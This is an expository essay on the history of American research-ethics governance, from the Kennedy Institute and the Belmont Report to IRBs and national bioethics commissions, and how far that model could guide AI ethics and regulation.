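# Bioethics governance as a model for AI: the Kennedy Institute, the Belmont Report and review boards

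## The Kennedy Institute and the rules for research on people

In the United States, a researcher who wants to use federal money for a study on people usually first needs permission from an institutional review board (IRB), a committee at the researcher's own institution. IRB members work under federal regulations that officials trace to the Belmont Report, a statement of three ethical principles that a national commission submitted in 1978. Scholars at the Kennedy Institute of Ethics, a centre at Georgetown University in Washington, D.C., helped build this system, mostly as drafters and advisers.

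Since the late 2010s, writers on artificial intelligence have asked whether their own field could copy bioethics. In AI and Faith's *What Can Bioethics Teach AI Ethics?*, Matthew Gaudet, a lecturer in engineering at Santa Clara University, argues that medicine in the 1960s was in much the same position as the tech industry now. It had advanced quickly, raising moral questions that nobody had settled, and it lacked both the resources and the culture to make ethics part of ordinary practice. Within two decades bioethicists had changed that. Anyone hoping to repeat their success needs to know that the review committees came before the principles, since the order is easy to get wrong.

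### A centre for a new field

André Hellegers, a Dutch-born obstetrician, came to Georgetown as a professor in 1967 and founded the institute there in 1971. According to Georgetown University Library's *The Kennedy Institute of Ethics*, he wanted ethicists, doctors, scientists and demographers to work on the same problems because he thought them too large for any one discipline. The Kennedy family's foundation gave $1.35 million. The institute was originally called the Joseph and Rose Kennedy Institute for the Study of Human Reproduction and Bioethics, and its three divisions covered bioethics, population research and reproductive biology.

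Six months after the foundation announced the grant, Sargent Shriver, temporary chairman of the institute's advisers, reported in a progress letter that five ethicists were already at work in a rented building beside the campus (Kennedy Foundation, 1972). Shriver was not quite sure it was time yet to speak of a "field" of bioethics, but the letter included plans for an encyclopedia, a journal and an information centre under LeRoy Walters, one of the five. The information centre would cost about $75,000 a year, as much as three additional senior scholars.

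That was a sensible use of money at the time, because articles on medical ethics were appearing in journals of philosophy, theology, law and medicine, and before computers a reader in one discipline could not easily find work in the others. In 1973 the institute formally established its library, the first in the world for bioethics, and the staff were soon compiling a *Bibliography of Bioethics*. Warren Reich edited the *Encyclopedia of Bioethics*, which covered more than 300 terms and topics. In 1978 the institute added an electronic database of the literature.

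The Kennedy Institute of Ethics also began its Intensive Bioethics Course in 1975 for health professionals, and the course soon drew philosophers, policy makers and hospital chaplains. Two of the institute's scholars eventually taught all of the course's ethical theory. Tom Beauchamp, a Georgetown philosopher, taught utilitarianism, which judges acts by their consequences, and James Childress, whom Hellegers had recruited from the University of Virginia, taught the theories that start from duties. According to the institute's obituary of Beauchamp, *Remembering Tom Beauchamp (1939-2025)* (2025), someone attending the course put the pair in touch with an editor at Oxford University Press. Their lectures became *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* (1979), the standard text of principlism, a method of reasoning about cases by making a few general principles specific and weighing them against each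 other. The institute opened registration for the 47th course in February 2026.

### Committees first, principles later

Committee review of research on people began before the institute existed. On 8 February 1966, the US Surgeon General required institutions seeking Public Health Service grants for clinical research on human beings to explain how a committee of the investigator's colleagues would review the investigator's judgment in advance. The Public Health Service, a federal agency, then paid for much of the country's medical research. The policy survives in the agency's *Surgeon General's Directives*.

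The Service was meanwhile running a study at Tuskegee, Alabama. For four decades its researchers tracked syphilis in hundreds of poor Black men without treating it, even after antibiotics had become an established cure. Nobody told the men that they were in an experiment. The 1966 condition applied to grants, not to research the Service ran itself, and the study continued until it became public in 1972.

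In a 2004 HHS interview, LeRoy Walters called Tuskegee the "final push" towards legislation, after several earlier ones. Henry Beecher had described abuses of research subjects in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1966. Senator Walter Mondale had wanted a national commission on health science and society since the late 1960s, mainly to address genetics and the definition of death. *Roe v. Wade* was decided in 1973, and reports of experiments on live fetuses followed. Mondale's proposal was still pending when Senator Edward Kennedy held hearings on Tuskegee in 1973.

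The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW), to which the Service belonged, proposed regulations in October 1973 and published the final version on 30 May 1974, six weeks before the National Research Act became law on 12 July. The Act set up the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects (the National Commission) to study the ethics of biomedical and behavioural research. The Act also made institutional review boards (IRBs) a legal requirement for the first time. These are local committees that must approve covered research on people before it begins.

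The National Commission submitted the Belmont Report four years later, in September 1978, and it appeared in the *Federal Register* in April 1979. The Commission also finished a separate report on IRBs that September, which is preserved in the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare's *Protection of Human Subjects* (1978). It found that most of the 500 institutions that then had IRBs had had them for many years, since before any law required them. The Commission surveyed board members, investigators and research subjects at 61 institutions.

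In January 1981 the Food and Drug Administration and HEW's successor, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), each issued revised regulations. In 1991 HHS and 14 other departments and agencies adopted the Common Rule, a uniform set of rules identical to the core of the HHS regulations. It sets out what IRBs review and by what criteria. The agencies last revised it in 2017.

Accounts differ on how much of this came from the Belmont Report. HHS describes its regulations as based in large part on the report, and Walters thought that some of the report's questions reappear in them almost word for word. But *The creation of the Belmont Report and its effect on ethical principles* (Nagai, Nakazawa and Akabayashi, 2022) concludes that the report did not influence the basic sections of the 1981 rules, though it clearly shaped later guidance for gene therapy trials. The paper also finds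 that the report's makers were divided, with Beauchamp among those who had meant it only as a general moral framework. A report from 1978 cannot be the origin of a grant condition from 1966 or of regulations from 1974. At most it gave a working system a better justification and some sharper wording, which may still be a substantial contribution.

### Who served, and in what role

Histories of this period sometimes describe the Commission's advisers as commissioners. Nagai and colleagues, for example, call Walters a commissioner, but he is not on the membership list that HEW printed in 1978. By his own account, he wrote two position papers for the Commission, one on fetal research and one on general principles, and attended the conference that gave the Belmont Report its name. The only commissioner from Georgetown was Patricia King, whose post was at the university's law school. King lectured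 in the Intensive Bioethics Course for decades and is now one of the institute's faculty affiliates.

The table sets out the main appointments. Several come from the membership lists in the Institute of Medicine's *Society's Choices* (1995).

| Person | National body | Role | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patricia King | National Commission, 1974–78; President's Commission on medical ethics, 1979–80 | Commissioner on both | Institute of Medicine |
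| Tom Beauchamp | National Commission | Author of a paper on justice, then staff philosopher | Kennedy Institute of Ethics |
| James Childress | National Commission | Author of a background paper | Kennedy Institute of Ethics |
| James Childress | Biomedical Ethics Advisory Committee, 1988–89 | Member, by then back at Virginia | Institute of Medicine |
| LeRoy Walters | National Commission | Consultant | HHS |
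| LeRoy Walters | Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, National Institutes of Health | Chairman | Institute of Medicine |
| Robert Veatch | President's Commission, 1981–82 | Consultant | Georgetown University Library |
| Edmund Pellegrino | Biomedical Ethics Advisory Committee, 1988–89 | Member, while director of the institute | Institute of Medicine |

The institute's profile, *Tom Beauchamp*, gives late 1975 as the date Beauchamp joined the Commission's staff. That is probably too early. According to the obituary, he started on the Belmont Report on his second day, after the Belmont meeting, which took place in February 1976.

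Members of the institute also served on presidential bodies. Pellegrino chaired the President's Council on Bioethics under George W. Bush. Daniel Sulmasy, who now directs the institute, earlier served on the commission that Barack Obama set up to replace the council.

In the 1970s, though, the institute's people mostly contributed without a vote, by writing papers, drafting text and giving advice over the telephone. Walters remembered civil servants who were writing regulations phoning former consultants and commissioners about particular points, sometimes in strict confidence. Such a network depends on people who already know and trust each other, so it would be harder to reproduce than a committee.

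### The move into digital ethics

The institute's main venture into technology is Ethics Lab, where philosophers and designers build courses, work ethics exercises into other departments' teaching and run workshops for companies and government agencies. The lab's founding director, the philosopher Maggie Little, has said that Georgetown is using its history in ethics "to help found the field of digital ethics." She is claiming that Georgetown is repeating its earlier role, which does not commit her to reusing the earlier ideas. The lab says that new technology calls for new ethical frameworks as well as consulting established ones.

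Georgetown University's provost, rather than the institute, gives the fullest statement of the parallel, in *A Center on Digital Ethics*. The provost credits the institute with the basic text of bioethics, annual workshops and day-to-day service in health care, and proposes a new centre to do similar work for data and algorithms. The provost hopes that organisations will one day routinely have digital ethicists, as hospitals have bioethicists. The Center for Digital Ethics followed in 2022. Its first director, Laura DeNardis, studies internet governance. The centre and the institute now belong to Georgetown's Emergent Ethics Network, which Sulmasy directs.

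Little has been the most specific of the institute's scholars about AI itself. She told Kim (2024), in *Incubating at the intersection of AI and health*, that society should not have to rely on product developers to check their own work. She called for regulations that require standard audits or safety checklists, because without regulation a company that audits voluntarily loses market share to those that do not. Little also belonged to an 18-member working group on the use of big data, such as phone locations and social media activity, to predict HIV risk in sub-Saharan Africa. The group wanted an independent review board to evaluate plans for collecting the data. Little thus helped apply one part of the older system, the review board, to big data, though only for one kind of project and in a field close to medicine.

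Beyond that, there is little record of the institute's work on AI. None of the ten latest items in the scholars' section of the Kennedy Institute of Ethics' *All News and Announcements*, dated May 2024 to September 2026, is about AI. They cover disability, assisted suicide, new appointments and similar matters. The Center for Digital Ethics' *All News and Announcements* has more on the subject. In September and October 2026 alone, it included a lecture by DeNardis on AI governance, a study of AI-generated summaries and human memory, and a *New York Times* essay by the computer scientist Cal Newport on how much AI should frighten people. Little and the provost say they want to do for digital technology what the institute did for medicine, but neither works out which parts of bioethics should carry over. That argument comes mostly from people outside the institute.

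### A clearing house and a scandal

Gaudet, one of them, suggests in his essay that AI ethics may lack a central place of exchange like the Kennedy Institute or the Hastings Center, which opened in 1969 as the first academic centre for medical ethics. He is plainly right that the trouble is not a shortage of centres. The University of Michigan had opened a Center for Ethics, Society and Computing by early 2020 (Campus Technology, *U-M Research Center to Explore Ethics of AI*, 2020). Yale has a Digital Ethics Center under the philosopher Luciano Floridi, Cambridge has the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, and Georgia Tech announced a centre that was to make it "the leader in framing ethical concerns in technology." Georgetown has similar hopes. With several universities each wanting to be the hub, it is not surprising if none has become one.

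Counting centres does not establish that AI ethics lacks a hub, however. The Kennedy Institute became a hub because it kept the library, compiled the bibliography and ran the course. The library and bibliography helped people find literature, which online search has since made much easier. AI ethics could still use shared training that gives people from different disciplines a common vocabulary. The nearest thing to a common volume may be the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *State of AI Ethics Report*, whose contributors come from Georgetown, Cambridge and Cape Town, among other places.

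Gaudet also wonders whether industry would take more notice of a better organised field, but the history of research ethics gives little reason to expect it. Universities set up review committees because the Public Health Service would not fund them otherwise, and they were doing so five years before Hellegers had an institute. The scholars later made the system more coherent and trained people to think about it. Most AI companies do not depend on federal research grants, so a clearing house for AI ethics would need some other leverage over them.

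Gaudet also asks whether AI ethics needs a shock like Tuskegee. He does not wish for one, and he points out that AI and related technologies have already had enough scandals: Cambridge Analytica's use of personal data, the Boeing 737 Max crashes, failures of Tesla's Autopilot, and biased algorithms in sentencing and hiring. None of them produced a national commission. One difference may be that when the Tuskegee scandal broke, Mondale's proposal was already several years old and a federal department already had a review policy to build on, so the scandal gave Congress a reason to act on an existing plan.

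## A national commission and the calls for one on AI

The plan Congress acted on in 1974 was narrower than Walter Mondale's original one. In the late 1960s Mondale held Senate hearings on whether the government needed a formal way to deal with new life-science technologies. The press was reporting rumours of human cloning, and people had begun to discuss what became in vitro fertilisation. *What's the Use* (Brian and Cook-Deegan, 2017) recounts that the House of Representatives never responded to his efforts. Some scientists were hostile. Christiaan Barnard, the South African heart surgeon, and Arthur Kornberg of Stanford told Congress that moralisers with pens would use a commission to obstruct science and medicine. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, argued instead that many decisions about the new biology needed public deliberation.

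Tuskegee made Congress more likely to create a commission and gave it a definite problem to address, the treatment of people in experiments. The House now joined the effort. HEW had already appointed its own panel on the Tuskegee study, but Congress created a separate body and told it to report to Congress as well as to the executive branch. Capron (2017), in *Building the Next Bioethics Commission*, infers from this that Congress did not trust the department to deal with the matter internally.

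### What the Act gave the Commission

The *National Research Act* (1974) required the US Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare to appoint 11 commissioners from fields including medicine, law, theology and public affairs. Exactly five had to have done research on human subjects. The legal scholar George Annas complained that these five would dominate. Capron thinks they did not, since the Commission departed from the medical paternalism of the time. But he adds that the Commission accepted Congress's choice to leave review with institutional review boards, where researchers usually hold the majority.

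The Act provided daily pay for commissioners and let them hire staff and consultants. Besides its director and Beauchamp, the staff included a paediatrician, a sociologist and a psychologist. In a 2004 interview, Beauchamp recalled that most of the Commission's hours went into work between meetings, much of which the commissioners never saw. Barbara Mishkin, the assistant director, often wrote more of a report than anyone else. Without the staff, busy professors who met periodically could hardly have produced ten reports in four years.

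Congress also chose most of the Commission's questions. It asked what consent should require when the subjects were children, prisoners or people in institutions for the mentally infirm, and it asked for policies on psychosurgery and ways to monitor IRBs. It gave the Commission about four months to report on research with living fetuses, the most controversial subject. Until the Commission reported, HEW could not conduct or support research on a living fetus before or after an induced abortion, except to help that fetus survive. This ban gave researchers who disliked the idea of a commission a reason to want this one to finish.

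The Commission's influence came mainly from section 205, which required the Secretary to respond to its recommendations. Within 60 days of receiving a recommendation, the Secretary had to publish it in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, and invite comments. Within 180 days of publication, the Secretary had to decide whether the proposed action was appropriate for protecting subjects in research that the department ran or supported. If it was, the Secretary had to act "as expeditiously as is feasible"; if not, the Secretary had to publish that decision with "an adequate statement of the reasons".

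The Secretary could reject a recommendation but could not ignore it. When the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (1977) printed the Commission's report on prisoners, it warned readers that the views were not necessarily its own. Beauchamp remembered that the staff saw the reports on particular subjects as the important ones, because each proposal would either become law or require the department to explain why it had not.

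The duty to respond covered only recommendations made under section 202, which set out the Commission's work on human subjects. In a letter accompanying the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects' *Disclosure of Research Information*, the chairman, Kenneth Ryan, conceded that the report's proposals fell outside this mandate and did not require a response. He hoped the department would find them reasonable.

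The duty did not cover Section 203 either. That section called for a study of the "ethical, social, and legal implications" of advances in biomedical and behavioural research and technology, which was more or less Mondale's original idea. The resulting study, the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects' *Implications of Advances in Biomedical and Behavioral Research* (1979), has had few readers. According to Brian and Cook-Deegan, the Commission left most of it to a contractor, and it runs to 568 barely coherent pages. This is an awkward precedent for AI, because a commission told to consider the implications of AI would have a task much closer to this study than to the report on prisoners.

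### How the FDA came to withdraw a rule

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, was part of HEW. It already had rules for the boards that reviewed trials of new drugs. On 8 August 1978, in *Standards for Institutional Review Boards for Clinical Investigations*, it proposed extending those rules to trials of the other products it regulated.

The Commission finished its own report on IRBs on 1 September. According to the text printed in *Institutional Review Boards* (1978), from the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW), virtually every federal agency with a policy on human subjects had borrowed HEW's standards, but many had altered the wording or added requirements, and local boards had to work out which version applied. The commissioners wanted HEW to write one set of rules for all federally regulated research, such as research done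 to satisfy the FDA. Nagai and colleagues report that the commissioners also criticised the FDA's August proposal on the ground of protecting subjects' interests.

HEW published the report on 30 November and now had to consider changing its rules. This was a problem for the FDA, which had said in its own proposal that its rules should be compatible with HEW's, if not identical to them. In April 1979 the FDA (1979) proposed separate protections for children in research, adopting the Commission's findings "as interpreted by the Secretary". On 14 August it withdrew the IRB proposal, citing the Commission's report as the reason in its notice, *Withdrawal of Proposal* (1979).

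The FDA published a new proposal the same day, alongside a revision of HEW's rules (Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, 1979). It allowed 90 days for comment and held hearings that autumn in Bethesda, San Francisco and Houston. The FDA issued the final version, *Protection of Human Subjects* (1981), on 27 January 1981, one day after HHS issued its own. The two sets of regulations gave IRBs a common framework.

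The Commission had no power to give the FDA orders. It got part of what it asked for because the law required the Secretary to consider its report, and because the FDA belonged to the Secretary's department and wanted consistent rules. The commissioners had wanted a single set of rules, but the FDA kept a separate one. HEW was also late. The Act allowed 180 days for a decision, with no penalty for missing the deadline, and HEW's proposal appeared 257 days after it published the report.

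### Whether the Belmont Report changed the regulations

The Commission's report on IRBs was the one that prompted the FDA to act. In the Belmont Report, the Commission made no specific recommendations for administrative action and asked only that HEW adopt the report as a statement of policy, so the Secretary had much less to accept or refuse. Beauchamp thought at first that, as the newest member of staff, he had been handed "the dregs of the assignment." He estimated that the commissioners' discussions of the Belmont Report in session would fill fewer than 100 pages of transcript.

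Nagai and colleagues found that the Belmont Report did not shape the basic rules of 1981 and came up only late in the process. They attribute the rules to other pressures. HEW supervised research through its grants, whereas the FDA enforced legal requirements on clinical trials, so officials had to find a framework that suited both. HEW also wanted to exempt research with almost no risk, such as many social and educational surveys.

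The people involved disagreed about this when HHS interviewed them in 2004. According to Nagai and colleagues, LeRoy Walters, the commissioner Albert Jonsen, the philosopher Stephen Toulmin and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) liaison Charles McCarthy all saw an effect on federal regulations. Duane Alexander, the staff paediatrician, thought some effect possible. The staff director Michael Yesley, the consultant Robert Levine and Mishkin shared Beauchamp's more modest view.

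Beauchamp is harder to class as a sceptic. When his interviewer remarked that the report was "pretty clearly the basis for the regulations", he agreed, saying that this had surprised him and that he did not know who had brought it about. His testimony is good evidence of what the staff intended, but not of what officials did afterwards. On that question the documents are a better guide, although officials can use an idea without citing it. The sceptics probably have the stronger case on the core rules, which HEW had first issued in 1974.

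For gene therapy, by contrast, the path from principle to procedure is fairly easy to follow. In its 1977 report on children, the Commission recommended that when an IRB could not properly settle a case, a national body should review it in public against the three principles: respect for persons, beneficence (doing good and limiting harm) and justice. The next year, HEW proposed rules that included national review for exceptional cases. In 1982 a successor body, the President's Commission, suggested that NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee conduct such reviews for gene therapy.

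The committee formed a working group that included Walters. The group turned the principles into seven questions that anyone proposing a trial had to answer. The questions covered the disease, the alternatives, the likely harms, the likely benefits, and how researchers would select patients fairly, obtain consent from patients or their parents, and protect privacy. NIH approved the first trial, for an inherited enzyme deficiency, in July 1990.

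### Commissions after 1978

Congress gave the President's Commission, which sat from 1980 to 1983, a stronger version of the same power. It could send recommendations to any federal agency, and the agency had to act on them or publish its reasons for declining. Capron, who worked on the commission, came to think this authority was "less than it seemed". Only Congress could act against an agency that failed to answer, and nobody was left to complain once the commission closed.

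The commission's record suggests that federal agencies' duty to respond to it had little effect on whether its recommendations were adopted. According to Brian and Cook-Deegan, every state adopted a statute modelled on its report *Defining Death* (1981). State legislatures had no duty to respond, so the report must have succeeded by persuasion. Federal agencies did have that duty when the commission reported in 1982 on compensation for people injured in research, but Capron found that federal research offices had still not acted 35 years later. Agencies did accept the recommendation that they all share one set of rules, but they took a decade to agree on the Common Rule.

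Schwartz (2017), in *A Broader Bioethics*, credits only two national commission reports with an "indisputably transformative" effect on policy: *Defining Death* and the Belmont Report. Given the argument over the Belmont Report, "indisputably" is too strong. Schwartz also describes a trade-off that any new commission would face. American commissions have worked at arm's length from the officials they advise, which protects their independence but makes them easy to ignore. Closer collaboration might make their advice more useful but less credible.

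Congress tried again in the late 1980s with a Biomedical Ethics Advisory Committee, which produced no reports. It answered to a board of six senators and six representatives, who could not agree on how to fill a vacancy. From the mid-1990s, presidents appointed the commissions themselves by executive order.

George W. Bush's President's Council on Bioethics, first chaired by the physician and philosopher Leon Kass, gave up the usual search for consensus. In its 2002 report on cloning, the members unanimously called for a ban on cloning to produce children but split ten to seven against cloning for research. They published their separate reasons. Barack Obama's commission put public engagement and education first. Brian and Cook-Deegan defend this sort of work because a commission can give politicians time to think while tempers cool, or help a divided public understand its own disagreement.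 This work is useful, but it is very different from drafting rules on research with prisoners.

Obama's commission held its last meeting in August 2016. About five years later, a working group convened by leaders of the National Academy of Sciences called for a successor (Wolf, Charo and colleagues, *Recommending a New Presidential Bioethics Commission*). The group listed AI in medicine and public health among the subjects no commission had addressed, and worried about algorithms that bring racial bias from unrepresentative data into patient care.

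### A Belmont report with the force of law

Patton (2025), in *We need a Belmont report for AI*, goes further and argues that the United States needs a comparable report on AI as a whole, together with the legal infrastructure that produced the original. Patton, a philosopher at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, thinks the Belmont Report was so important because it gave medicine a new ethical basis "with the force of law". An equivalent for AI would need a great deal of support from companies and public bodies, and Patton thinks the Belmont model is well suited to winning it. Patton also argues that polarised politics need not prevent this, because the 1970s were politically divided too.

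The phrase about law is misleading as a description of the Belmont Report, which was not legally binding. The legal requirements came from the older grant conditions, HEW's regulations and the Act. Congress could commission an equally good report on AI, but companies would be free to ignore it.

Patton's proposal can accommodate this correction because it also asks for the legal infrastructure. But it would then depend mostly on the statute. The 1974 statute had the advantage of placing its duty, in Section 205, on a Secretary who already funded the research and had just issued rules for it. A similar duty for AI would need an official with comparable authority over AI companies. Congress would have to create that authority first, which would probably be harder than appointing a commission.

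Patton has a good case on political division. Congress assigned the Commission the question of fetal research the year after *Roe v. Wade*, and HEW issued rules on it in August 1975. But the question was narrow, and the temporary ban meant that leaving it unanswered had consequences. Mondale's proposal was broader and had no such ban, and it made no progress for years.

Patton also wants to prevent harms, whereas the National Commission was largely a response to harm already done. Gene therapy is a more encouraging precedent, since NIH had its review questions ready in the mid-1980s, years before it approved a trial. The task was easier because the reviewers were dealing with one technique and a suitable committee already existed.

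Capron recommends that Congress make the next bioethics commission a permanent body, with members appointed by the president for staggered terms, so that somebody remains to press for action. He also expects it to work from particular problems, as earlier commissions did, instead of announcing grand principles and applying them. His example is France's national ethics committee, which has sat since 1983 and had issued more than 120 reports by 2017. Because AI changes so quickly, a standing committee seems better suited to it than a single report.

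### The American Enterprise Institute's council

M. Anthony Mills of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, made nearly the opposite complaint in *A President's Council on Artificial Intelligence* (The New Atlantis, November 2023), arguing that politicians were turning to regulation by reflex. Mills wanted someone to ask what the technology is for, in addition to the regulators' question of whether a system is safe and fair to deploy. The essay proposed a presidential council modeled on Kass's, with technical experts alongside philosophers and social scientists. It would advise without regulating and would not hide its disagreements.

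Mills foresaw two objections. Critics had accused Bush's council of imposing its views on the public, and people who wanted stronger federal action on AI would find a new council too weak. Mills took the two complaints together as a sign of tensions that such a council could help address. This answers the charge of weakness too quickly, because a council might hold an excellent discussion of what AI is for without changing what any company does.

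The White House did not take up the idea, so AEI launched its own Council on AI Ethics on 23 February 2026. Mills leads the council, whose 19 members include theologians, law professors, a computer scientist and an Air Force officer. Gervasini (2026) reports in *Council on AI ethics formed to balance innovation with human dignity* that Mills welcomed dissent at the launch and said the council hoped to reach parents and teachers as well as lawmakers.

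*Offloading Ourselves*, the council's founding document by Boyd, Drexel and Elmore, consists mostly of stories. A pastor has AI write the sermon in a busy week. A twice-divorced woman of 66 prefers a chatbot boyfriend to dating, and her son, a programmer, doubts that love should be so easy. Military systems pick out targets faster than the person who approves each strike can check them. The essay is about what such uses do to character and responsibility, and Boyd, Drexel and Elmore deliberately leave open how society as a whole should respond. Congress, by contrast, required the National Commission to recommend the circumstances, if any, in which the government could support fetal research.

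One member, the Duke law professor Nita Farahany, hopes the council can point out policies that officials are neglecting. It may well do so, but it has no statutory power and no official has to reply. It also lacks special access to information, which Brian and Cook-Deegan count among the advantages of a government commission. The National Commission could require any federal department to supply the information it needed. An AI commission would need a wider power, because companies hold much of the information it would want.

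## From the Belmont principles to AI principles

The National Commission had to write its own list of ethical principles, whereas an AI commission today could start from dozens of existing ones. Albert Jonsen, one of the commissioners, recalled in *The Birth of the Belmont Report* that they first asked five ethicists, including James Childress, to explain what ethical principles were and how people used them. The commissioners then settled the outline at the Belmont retreat in Maryland, which PRIM&R's *40 Years of Research Ethics* dates to 13–16 February 1976.

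### From seven principles to three

At the retreat, Karen Lebacqz, a theologian on the Commission, proposed seven principles. Nagai and colleagues list them as respect for self-determination, benefit to the individual subject, benefit to other people, minimal harm to the subject, minimal harm to others, distributive justice and compensatory justice. Stephen Toulmin, then the staff philosopher, wanted to add protection of the weak. Joseph Brady, a behavioural biologist, thought all eight would fit under three headings: beneficence, freedom and justice. Many commissioners understood "freedom" as respect for persons, and the principle took that name.

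The retreat produced principles close to three interim ones that HEW had published in August 1974, which were to minimise harm, treat people fairly and respect subjects by requiring their informed consent. The retreat's main achievement was probably getting the commissioners to agree on a list.

The commissioners had agreed on the words for their principles without being sure what the words meant. When Tom Beauchamp joined the staff and asked, the staff director, Michael Yesley, told him it was his job to find out. In his 2004 interview, Beauchamp said he did so by questioning commissioners and staff. The commissioners found his draft too philosophical and had him take out Kant and Mill, because members of review boards would have to read it. Near the end, Beauchamp, Toulmin and Jonsen spent a day in a meeting room agreeing on every word.

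Sources disagree about how much of the Belmont Report Beauchamp wrote. Nagai and colleagues say Toulmin wrote the first draft and Beauchamp partly revised the passages on justice. According to PRIM&R, the commissioners produced a first draft at the retreat itself. A notice from Barack Obama's bioethics commission, *Tom Beauchamp, Ph.D., to Address Commission* (2013), calls Beauchamp a joint author. In *An Interview with Tom Beauchamp, Early Bioethics Innovator* (Galt, 2016), Beauchamp says he inherited about fifty pages and threw away all but four. These accounts are mostly consistent if Toulmin wrote an early draft and Beauchamp replaced nearly all of it.

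The 2013 notice, Galt's introduction and the institute's profile all give 1975 as the year Beauchamp arrived. Late 1976 seems more likely, because he remembered that the draft he inherited was from then and said he spent two years on the report.

### What each principle requires

The commissioners paired each principle with a practical requirement. Respect for persons leads to informed consent, beneficence to an assessment of risks and benefits, and justice to fair selection of subjects.

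*The Belmont Report* defines respect for persons as letting people make their own decisions and protecting those who cannot. Consent is valid only if subjects have the relevant information, understand it and agree freely. The commissioners thought that telling subjects what doctors customarily tell patients was not enough, because research takes place where no common understanding exists yet. They suggested asking what a "reasonable volunteer" would need to know, given that the procedure is not necessary for their own care.

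The Belmont Report treats beneficence as an obligation rather than an act of kindness. Reviewers should consider separately how likely each harm is and how severe it would be, and ask whether the study needs human subjects at all. Benefits to society can count in a study's favour, but risks to the subjects normally carry special weight.

The commissioners illustrated the principle of justice with an example from the 19th century, when poor hospital ward patients bore most of the burdens of research while private patients got most of the benefits. Under this principle, researchers should not choose subjects because they are easy to find or manipulate.

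The commissioners did not rank the three principles. In practice consent comes first, since a study without it usually cannot go ahead, even if it would be very useful. Beauchamp thought justice had become a distant third, and Lebacqz agreed that the commissioners never fully spelled out what it required. Toulmin told HHS in 2004 that the commissioners had not thought hard enough about how to balance the principles in particular cases.

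Beauchamp also objected to "respect for persons", which he called "a kind of mishmash". He wanted a principle of respect for autonomy that covered people who can decide for themselves, with everyone else protected under beneficence. The chairman, Kenneth Ryan, refused to reopen the question. In *Karen Lebacqz*, a 2004 HHS interview, Lebacqz defended the Commission's wording, arguing that children are persons even though they are not autonomous.

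Both versions would protect a child from a dangerous experiment, so much of this dispute is about how neatly the principles are organised. The difference matters more when a child objects to a harmless experiment. The commissioners wanted researchers to honour such objections unless the study offered a treatment unavailable elsewhere. That rule is easier to explain as respect for the child than as a way of doing the child good.

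### The textbook's four principles

Beauchamp got his way in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, the textbook he wrote with Childress. Its four principles are respect for autonomy, nonmaleficence (avoiding harm), beneficence and justice. Some scholars have assumed that the book took its principles from the Belmont Report, but Beauchamp said this was false. The Kennedy Institute of Ethics records that the two men signed their book contract about five weeks before Beauchamp joined the Commission's staff. Their lectures had dealt with clinical medicine, and Beauchamp used what he learned about research ethics at the Commission in the book. Childress's suggestions also reached the report through his conversations with Beauchamp. Both texts were finished in 1978.

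The four principles are too general to determine what to do in a particular case, so Beauchamp and Childress rely on specifying and balancing them. Specifying a principle means turning it into a narrower rule for a kind of case. For example, "respect autonomy" is little help to a surgeon whose patient is unconscious. A more specific rule might require the surgeon to get consent from the patient if possible, or otherwise from someone entitled to decide, and allow surgery without consent only if waiting would be dangerous.

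Balancing is used for conflicts that remain. Suppose a patient with a serious infection asks a doctor not to tell the patient's partner. Respecting the patient's wishes favours silence, but preventing harm favours a warning. Neither automatically takes priority, so the doctor has to give reasons for thinking that one matters more in this case.

Many people skip this work. Beauchamp told Galt that there were "two principlisms": the theory in the book and the four words on a slide at a convention. A man from Pakistan had once complained to him, rather angrily, that medical students had to learn the principles for exams although nobody knew what they implied. Beauchamp replied that he could hardly be held responsible for people who did not read the book.

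### Principles for AI

AI ethics has mostly borrowed bioethics' short list of principles. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) reports that at least 84 public and private initiatives had issued principles or similar statements for AI by 2019. It cites a review by Luciano Floridi and colleagues, who found that many of these lists converged on something close to medicine's four principles. An expert group advising the European Commission proposed respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. The first three have obvious counterparts among the medical principles, but the list omits beneficence and adds explicability.

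Floridi and colleagues used "explicability" to mean that people should be able to understand how a system works and find out who is responsible for it. A well-known medical example shows why they might want both. Researchers trained a model to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, and it rated patients with asthma as lower risk. These patients had done well in the training data because hospitals had given them intensive care. A hospital that used the predictions to decide whom to send home could have put patients with asthma in serious danger. Doctors who could see what the model had learned would have had a good chance of catching the mistake.

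Critics reply that this does not call for a fifth principle, because doctors already need to explain a system's advice to obtain informed consent and avoid harm, and patients need an explanation to challenge an unfair decision. Defenders answer that explicability is a different sort of principle, which makes it possible to apply the other four. Beauchamp did not comment on AI in his interview with Galt, but when asked whether changes in medicine called for new principles, he said that the existing four needed more careful specification instead.

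The critics are probably right about where the need for explanations comes from. Adding explicability to the list of principles may still be a useful reminder. But a patient, a doctor and a regulator need different explanations of the same system, and the word "explicability" doesn't specify how much explanation each can expect.

### Consent from the people in the data

In February 2024, Kristen Greene and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) proposed using the Belmont Report more directly, by having AI researchers apply its three principles to the people whose data train their systems. Respect for persons would require informed consent, including for data that researchers now collect from the web without asking. Beneficence would mean designing studies to minimise the risk to those people. Justice would require researchers to watch for unfair exclusion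 as well as unfair burdens, because face recognition systems trained mainly on one demographic group work less well on others.

This was the researchers' own work, not official NIST guidance. Greene said they were not advocating more regulation, and that companies outside the federal rules could choose whether to adopt ethical review.

The proposal makes sense for a study that recruits people and records their voices or faces, but it is much harder to apply to text from millions of websites, whose writers may be impossible to trace. The commissioners also expected subjects to be free to withdraw at any time, but removing one person's influence from a trained model is harder than deleting a file. The principles can conflict here too. If members of a small group refuse consent more often than others, respecting their refusal may produce a system that works badly for that group.

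Wolpe argues in *We Have Met AI, and It Is Not Us* that bioethics mostly deals with episodes in a person's life, such as an operation, a transplant or a drug trial, and that AI is different. Informed consent suits an episode because somebody can ask for it beforehand. A person who encounters AI systems all day, often without noticing, cannot sensibly sign a form each time. The contrast is less sharp for some uses of AI, because applying for a loan or a job is also an episode, even if the applicant never learns that software took part in the decision.

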